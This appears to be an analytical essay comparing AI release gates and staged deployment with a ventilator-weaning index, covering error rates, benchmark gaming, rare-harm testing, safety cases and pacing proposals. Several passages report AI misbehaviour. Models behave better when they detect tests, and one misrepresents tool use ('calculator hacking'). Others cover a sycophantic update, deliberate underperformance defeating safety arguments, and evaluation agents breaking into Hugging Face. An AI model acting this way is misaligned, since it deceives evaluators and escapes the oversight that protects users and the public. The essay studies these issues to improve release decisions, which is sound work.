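The comparison breaks down most clearly over error rates. Researchers know roughly how often the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) is wrong, but nobody knows this for most AI release gates. A single score is also riskier for AI systems than for patients, because developers can train a model to do well on the test, the worst harms are rare, and some kinds of release are irreversible. But AI developers have some advantages over clinicians, since they can test the same model thousands of times and can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers.

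### Missing outcomes

Researchers can measure the RSBI's errors because failure is common, quick and easy to recognise. Epstein, of Tufts University, puts failed extubations at 2% to 25% of patients, depending on the group. Most researchers count an extubation as failed if the patient needs a new tube within a set time limit, which ranges from 24 to 72 hours. *Reintubation in the ICU* reports that 27 of 180 patients needed the tube again within 72 hours. Of those, 22 needed it on the first day, so they count as failures under any limit in that range.

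AI releases have no such agreed definition of failure. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, require actual harm, while others include events that could have caused it. There is also no agreement on how much harm is required. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A security breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. The same release could therefore be a success under one definition and a failure under another, which would change the gate's error rate.

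Even with an agreed definition, there would be too few releases to learn from. Yang and Tobin had 28 patients who failed, which still left the RSBI's specificity very uncertain. If a developer released one model a month and 29% failed, as in a typical RSBI study, collecting 28 failures would take about eight years. By then the early models would have little in common with the later ones.

The closest thing to a follow-up study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies, then counted them again in real use after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The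 worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. This evidence is useful, but it covers only four releases. It also measures how often a model misbehaves, so someone still has to decide what rate would make the release a mistake.

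Developers of narrower products can collect better data. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the results of the chatbot's automated safety check. The researchers could then calculate the check's sensitivity and specificity, much as one would for the RSBI.

The lack of data on AI gates' error rates weakens any claim that they are as inaccurate as the RSBI, since a particular gate may be far better. It also makes relying on a gate harder to justify, whereas a hospital that uses the RSBI can at least estimate how many patients the index will misclassify.

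### Training for the test

A patient has no reason to practise for the RSBI and would gain nothing from a misleadingly good score, whereas a developer may gain a great deal from a good benchmark result.

Goodhart's law began with the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the familiar, more general version to Strathern, who said that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

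A company can pass a benchmark without cheating even when its models fall short of the pass mark in real use. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would solve 70% of tasks in real use. Chance typically moves each version's benchmark score up or down by about two points. The best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, so the company will probably clear a pass mark of 73%.

Optimizing harder for a score can help, do nothing or do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the result depends on whether the models' real quality or the error in their scores has the more extreme values. If quality does, the top scorers are still good. If error does, the top scores come mostly from error, and choosing by score can eventually make the model worse. OpenAI's sycophantic update may have been a mild case of this, since the company had trained it partly on users' approval.

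Language models are especially good at learning the outward signs of a quality. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model may learn to write "I may be wrong" without getting any better at judging when it is wrong. A model may also refuse a harmful request, then comply when the wording changes slightly. When a release gate sets a limit on ability, as with pretraining loss, a developer may want a worse score and can often produce one.

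A model can also distort its own results. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, but classified only 5.4% of real conversations that way. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use, even if nobody intended this.

A hospital can lower its rate of failed extubations by keeping every patient on the ventilator longer, so medical metrics can be gamed too. Patients don't train for the RSBI, but its sensitivity still fell after the first study. A benchmark can lose accuracy for the same reasons and then lose more because developers optimize for it. This difference probably adds the most to the warning against relying on a single metric. Keeping the benchmark secret and replacing it regularly would help, although a new one has no track record.

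### How much risk is acceptable?

The highest acceptable chance of failure depends on how much harm each mistake does. Here, p is the probability that a patient or an AI system would fail if released. C<sub>fail</sub> is the harm from releasing one that fails, compared with holding it back, and C<sub>hold</sub> is the harm from holding back one that would have succeeded.

The expected cost of releasing is p × C<sub>fail</sub>, and the expected cost of holding is (1 − p) × C<sub>hold</sub>. Releasing makes sense only if the first is smaller:

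p × C<sub>fail</sub> < (1 − p) × C<sub>hold</sub>

which rearranges to

p < C<sub>hold</sub> / (C<sub>hold</sub> + C<sub>fail</sub>)

The idea goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived limits of this kind for deciding when to test and when to treat. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. That limit means the doctor counts a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

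If a failed extubation is nine times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the highest acceptable risk of failure is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A passing RSBI leaves about a 17% risk, so it doesn't justify removing the tube. It would do so only if a failure were less than about five times as bad as a delay. More than half of the patients with a failing score would fail extubation, so waiting is right unless a failure is less than about 0.7 times as bad as a delay. If the ratio of the two harms is outside the range from 0.7 to 5, the index wouldn't change the decision.

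Nobody has measured the true ratio. The rise in mortality that Burns and colleagues report can't replace it because it leaves out the harm of waiting. A 17% risk may be acceptable if a pass leads only to a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT).

For AI systems, the ratio of the harm from a failure to the harm from a delay can be almost anything. If a faulty marketing assistant would cost a company about as much as a delayed one, the highest acceptable chance of failure is 50%, and a rough test is enough. If a failure would be 999 times as harmful as a delay, the limit is 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule for releasing models and uses it to calculate how much testing a given tolerance for risk requires.

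The formula is hard to apply to AI because the company loses revenue when it holds a model back, while other people may bear most of the harm if the model fails. A company and a regulator could therefore use the same formula and reach opposite decisions.

It is also easy to count the same risk twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns about this in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion attack. The expected loss is $10 million, whether one multiplies the 10% by the average loss from a dangerous model, $100 million, or multiplies the overall 0.1% chance of an attack by the full $10 billion. Multiplying the 10% by the $10 billion would give $1 billion, which is a hundred times too large.

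### Rare harms

A limit of 0.1% is very hard to check by testing. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and drug safety researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial.

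The table combines this with the cost formula, using exact values where the failure rate is too high for the approximation.

| Cost of a failure, compared with an unnecessary hold | Highest acceptable chance of failure | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times | 10% | 29 |
| 99 times | 1% | 299 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Many benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, but these are seldom independent, representative trials, so even that many may not be enough for the last row.

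Questions written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a system failed on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.57%, assuming the requests were independent. If they came in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide as much information as about 150 independent requests, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

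The benchmark questions also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the benchmark questions were over three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Real attackers' requests may be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those requests to check.

The most serious problem is that a benchmark treats each answer as a trial, while the cost formula needs the chance that a whole release fails. If a model received a billion messages and 0.1% of its answers were harmful, it would give a million harmful answers. To keep the chance of even one catastrophic answer among those billion below 0.1%, the rate per answer would have to be under one in a trillion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about three trillion trials with no catastrophic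 answers.

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare risks from fewer tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten, which is still a wide margin. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those in real use.

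Mathematical proof can also replace some of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion runs. If a proof covered all but a millionth of the cases, about 3,000 runs on the remaining cases would be enough. But a proof needs an exact definition of failure, which exists for a sorting program but not for harmful medical advice.

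When harms are more common, AI testing compares well with medicine. Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks overstate their case, because 299 suitable questions are enough to detect a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, and seven of the eight test sets in the study had that many. Developers can run much larger tests when a computer can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models on a million school mathematics problems per evaluation and could distinguish a failure rate of 0.025% from one of 0.061%. Nobody could measure one patient's breathing a million times under identical conditions. This capacity for repeated testing weakens the warning for frequent, easily recognised failures.

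### Taking a decision back

If an extubation fails, staff can put the tube back. The mistake can still seriously harm the patient, but someone is usually at the bedside when the patient starts to struggle.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers more easily than a doctor can put a patient back on a ventilator. After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the earlier version for every user. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm already done, though, and it helps only if somebody notices the problem. Flattery is easy to spot, but a criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to report it.

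Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, copy it, or train it further to remove its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe guidance that developers should add safeguards, stop deployment or recall the model if they find an unacceptable risk after release. None of these measures affects copies that other people already have.

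Reversibility therefore changes C<sub>fail</sub>. If a failure would be 9 times as bad as a delay for a hosted model and 999 times as bad once the weights were public, the acceptable risk would drop from 10% to 0.1%. The same test result could justify hosting the model but not publishing its weights. The RSBI's record understates the danger of relying on a single metric to publish weights, because a doctor who trusts a misleading score can still try to correct the mistake.

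### One patient or many people

An extubation decision mainly affects one patient, who may benefit from it and also bears the risk. Doctors can adjust the limit to that patient's preferences. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a younger man with school-age children may accept a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older man would. An AI developer sets one limit for everybody, including people who never use the model.

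The limit becomes stricter if the possible harm from a model is much larger than the benefit people lose by waiting. The number of people affected doesn't make it stricter by itself, because if a model could harm a million people or help a million, the harm and the lost benefit in the formula both grow by the same factor.

A fault in an AI model can also affect every hospital that uses it, whereas one patient's failed extubation doesn't make another's more likely. If doctors extubate 1,000 patients who each have a 17% risk of failure, about 170 will fail, and the total will rarely be below 145 or above 195. The hospital can plan for that and learn from the first few cases. If 1,000 hospitals adopt the same model at once, and it has a 17% chance of a serious hidden fault, there is an 83% chance that none has a problem and a 17% chance that they all do. The expected number of failures is the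 same, but no hospital can learn from another's failure before adopting the model. This shared risk strengthens the warning for widely used models and is also a reason to stagger their adoption.

### Is this only ordinary test theory?

Someone could object that the argument doesn't need the comparison with ventilator patients. Sensitivity, pretest probability and the cost formula apply to any test, so an engineer who knows them could criticise a release gate without having heard of the RSBI. The comparison might even mislead readers, who could mistake the 17% figure for a fact about AI.

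The objection is right about the mathematics, but the RSBI adds a history of what happened when people relied on a plausible number. In test theory, a gate can delay people without making them detectably safer, but it took a randomised trial to show that the RSBI probably did. The theory also gives no way to predict that a test will stay in many hospitals' protocols after guidelines begin advising against it. A developer who knows this history has a practical reason to ask whether anyone has compared decisions made with and without the gate.

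One case can't show how often single-metric tests perform worse than expected. The RSBI is an interesting example partly because its record is poor. A test that had worked well for 35 years would have suggested a different lesson.

Drug approval may be a better comparison for some AI release decisions. Kaur compares it to AI evaluation, noting that early regulators took a lack of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide. Regulators then required trials large enough to support the claims made for a drug. New drugs resemble AI models more than patients on a ventilator do, because the maker profits from approval, millions of people may be exposed, and the worst harms can be too rare to show up in testing. Drug safety is probably the better guide for a check meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, while the RSBI is a closer match for a quick check that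 staff repeat often and that can hold back a model that is ready.

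## What would a screen followed by a supervised trial look like for AI?

A developer would release its models in stages. It would use inexpensive automated tests to choose which models go on to a limited trial, and the trial results to choose which ones the public can use. It would then widen access gradually, watch for problems and keep a way to withdraw the model. Large AI companies already do much of this, but there is little public evidence about how often their tests and trials lead to the right decision.

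### From weaning steps to release steps

The table adapts the weaning sequence to a new AI model.

| Weaning step | AI step | What decides | Who decides | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness check | Automated screen | Lenient pass marks, set in advance | Any employee, by applying a written rule | False holds |
| Spontaneous breathing trial (SBT) | Limited trial in conditions close to real use | Limits on serious errors, set in advance | Someone outside the product team, with outside testers if the stakes are high | False passes |
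| Extubation and observation | Wider release in stages, with monitoring | Incidents, complaints and checks of random samples | The team that runs the model | Further harm from a false pass |
| Putting the tube back | Return to an earlier version | Warning signs agreed in advance | Whoever is on duty | Lasting harm from a false pass |

The screen saves the cost of trying out hopeless models, and its pass marks can be lenient because the trial comes next.

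Reversing a release also takes preparation. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it still had the earlier version. A company's first model has no earlier version, so the company needs another fallback, such as employees who can still do the work themselves.

### An invented example

A hypothetical broadband company wants a model to answer customers' messages. Its benchmark has 1,000 test conversations, and the model must handle 95% of them correctly. The model scores 96%. If passing the benchmark were the only requirement, the company would now release the model to all its customers.

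Instead, the company runs a two-week trial with 1,200 real conversations. Employees read every reply and correct it if necessary before it goes out. The company decides beforehand which errors count as serious, such as promising a refund the customer isn't owed or revealing someone else's account details. The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its rate of serious errors is below 1%. The manager who applies this rule has no sales target.

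If employees find serious errors in 36 conversations (3%), the interval is about 2% to 4% and the model fails. Perhaps most of the errors involve customers who describe two problems at once, which nobody did in the test conversations. The company can add such conversations to the benchmark, fix the model and try again.

If they find only four (0.33%), the interval is about 0.1% to 0.9% and the model passes. At 100,000 conversations a month, the same rate would still mean about 330 serious errors, so customers need a quick way to reach a person. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would also have an 89% chance of never appearing in the trial.

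The 1% limit may itself be wrong. If the company's employees make serious errors in 2% of conversations, the limit could hold back a model that is better than they are. Randomly assigning conversations to the model or to employees working as usual would show how the two compare.

### What developers already do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has something like a screen and a confirmatory test. The screen is a set of automated tests with preset warning levels, called "indicative thresholds". The confirmatory test consists of "deep dives", which can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI runs its evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, but still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

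OpenAI's Astra model went through both parts. After warning in August about the model's cyber capability, OpenAI ran more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. The further evaluations confirmed the first warning, but one confirmed warning doesn't show how many dangerous models the automated tests would miss.

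In weaning, a patient who passes the readiness check still has to pass an SBT. But a model that stays below OpenAI's indicative thresholds may get no further testing, because the company's Safety Advisory Group can decide that it needs no deep dive. A deep dive can correct the error when the screen wrongly holds a model back, but a model that wrongly passes the screen may never get one. OpenAI's automated tests therefore need a higher specificity than a screen that is always followed by a trial.

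This division comes from the April 2025 version of the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it, so the details may have changed.

Developers also limit who can use a model, sometimes only at first. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published that day, described it as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it.

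Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This means Anthropic doesn't have to choose between releasing the model to everyone and releasing it to nobody, but the safeguards can take effect when they aren't needed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that an earlier version's safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes because of harmless requests. That could mean up to 50,000 interventions in a million sessions, and we don't know how many of them would be unnecessary.

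Limited access is a trial only if the developer records what happens and decides beforehand which results would prevent a wider release. The users also have to resemble those who would get access after that release. Organisations that Anthropic has vetted are unlikely to attack anyone, so a year without attacks by them would be weak evidence of what criminals would do with Mythos. Studies of the Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) in patients who had already passed a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT) have a similar problem, because the SBT had already screened out many of the patients likely to fail.

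Outside organisations now do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing, a trusted access programme and monitoring after launch.

### Safety cases

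After the screen and the trial, the broadband company still has to decide whether to release the model. It could base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Along with the benchmark score, the safety case would include the trial results, the limits on what the model can do and the plan for withdrawing it.

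Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments typical of such cases. The first, inability, is that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. For instance, the customer-service model may be too poor at programming to break into the company's systems. The second, control, is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skill. A payment system that blocks refunds above £50 is one such safeguard. The third, alignment, is that the model is unlikely to try to cause the harm. The evidence might be that it never attempted an improper refund in the trial.

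A case is much stronger if any one of its arguments would be enough than if it needs all of them. If it needs eight claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 66% chance that they all are. If either of two arguments would be enough, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong.

The 1% also assumes independence, which a deceptive model could undermine. If a model hid its abilities during testing, the company might wrongly accept the inability argument and also choose safeguards that were too weak. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that overcome deliberate underperformance, or else a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

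A safety case is also easier to write for a narrow product than for a general-purpose model, which people may use in ways its developer never considered. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The developer usually writes the case and has a strong incentive to make it persuasive, so someone independent should try to refute it.

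### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a mandatory wait before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The November proposal, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency make it much longer. Amodei wants to stop AI systems from building their successors without human intervention or understanding.

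Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. If AI slipped out of human control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. The delays would be this long only if all progress stopped during each wait, which is unlikely because the company could continue its research with older models.

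Waiting also reveals nothing by itself, just as two extra weeks on the ventilator wouldn't show whether a patient can breathe alone. Much depends on how people use the time. If a model caused a detectable problem once every 30 days on average, testers would have a 37% chance of seeing one in 14 days, 86% in 60 days and 95% in 90. However, they might not see problems that arise only when the model does AI research, because the rule forbids much of that work. A small supervised trial of such research at the end of the wait would help testers find them.

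Amodei's proposed legislation includes conditions as well as a delay. According to Parekh's summary, it includes capability thresholds that would block a model's training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

### Objections

A supervised trial can do harm. Customer-service replies are fairly easy to make safe because an employee can read them before they go out, just as the breathing tube stays in place during an SBT. Hacking tests are harder to contain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Isolated networks and closer monitoring reduce the danger, though Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But a model capable enough to need the test may still be able to escape it, so the developer may need a safety case before the trial can begin.

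Limited trials can also miss rare failures, although expanding in stages limits the damage. By the rule of three, the failure rate after n uses without a serious failure is probably at most about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the expected number of failures is then at most about

(3/n) × kn = 3k

A next stage of the same size could therefore have up to about three failures, and a stage ten times larger could have up to about 30, however large n is. A company can decide how fast to expand based on how many failures it could fix. This doesn't help if a single failure would be catastrophic, or if nobody would notice the failures.

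Some dangers arise before any release, because companies use their strongest models internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate precautions for research, internal use and external release. Models in training have no internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). But the 35 seconds start only when the instruction is given, so a fast shutdown makes little difference if it takes an hour to notice the problem.

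The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one of its frontier models. Amodei's legislation would go further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Without such a law, companies can drop these precautions when they become inconvenient.

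The hardest objection to answer is that commercial pressure can sway expert judgement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Seven of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audits. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

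Limits set in advance help, and outside testers are less likely to share the company's interest in a launch. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But the company's leaders still have the final say, so the testers can warn against a release but can't block it. Testers with legal power to block releases would be a stronger check, provided their income didn't depend on the companies they test.

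The threat of lawsuits might encourage caution too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that following AI laws should not protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Both writers think liability is necessary but not enough. Courts usually award damages only after the harm has happened, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company can pay.

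### Testing the gate itself

Tanios and colleagues could measure the effect of the RSBI gate because staff recorded the index for every patient but used it for only half of them. A developer could test an automated screen in the same way. It would score each new version of the customer-service model but choose at random whether the release team saw the score and had to follow it. Every version would still need to pass the supervised trial before release, so leaving out the screen would be fairly safe. The developer would then compare the two groups on how long versions took to reach customers, how many it had to withdraw and how many serious errors customers reported.

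Testing whether the screen reduces withdrawals would take many releases. If 10% of versions needed withdrawing without the screen and 5% with it, the developer would need about 435 versions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that made ten small updates a day could finish in about three months, but one that released a frontier model each month would need more than 70 years.

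Developers of frontier models would have to rely mainly on good records. For each model, they could write down the score, whether it passed the screen, and what happened afterwards, using a definition of failure chosen beforehand. Where a failure would do little harm, they could also send a random tenth of the rejected models to the supervised trial to check whether any were wrongly rejected.

OpenAI's framework includes a partial check, because deep dives are meant to validate the automated evaluations. How much they reveal depends on which models get one. If the automated tests flagged ten of 40 models and deep dives confirmed that eight of the ten were dangerous, the developer still wouldn't know how many of the other 30 were dangerous. If it also investigated six of those at random and found one dangerous model, the best guess would be that the screen had missed about five in all. With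 such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from one to nearly 20.

Even then, a deep dive is another test, and it could miss the same danger the first one missed. To check, developers could train models with known faults, mix them with sound ones and see which the gate stops. They could also apply the gate to old models whose history they know, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the gate's designers would make sure it caught failures they already knew about, so someone else should choose the faults and the old models, and keep them secret until the designers have set the pass marks.
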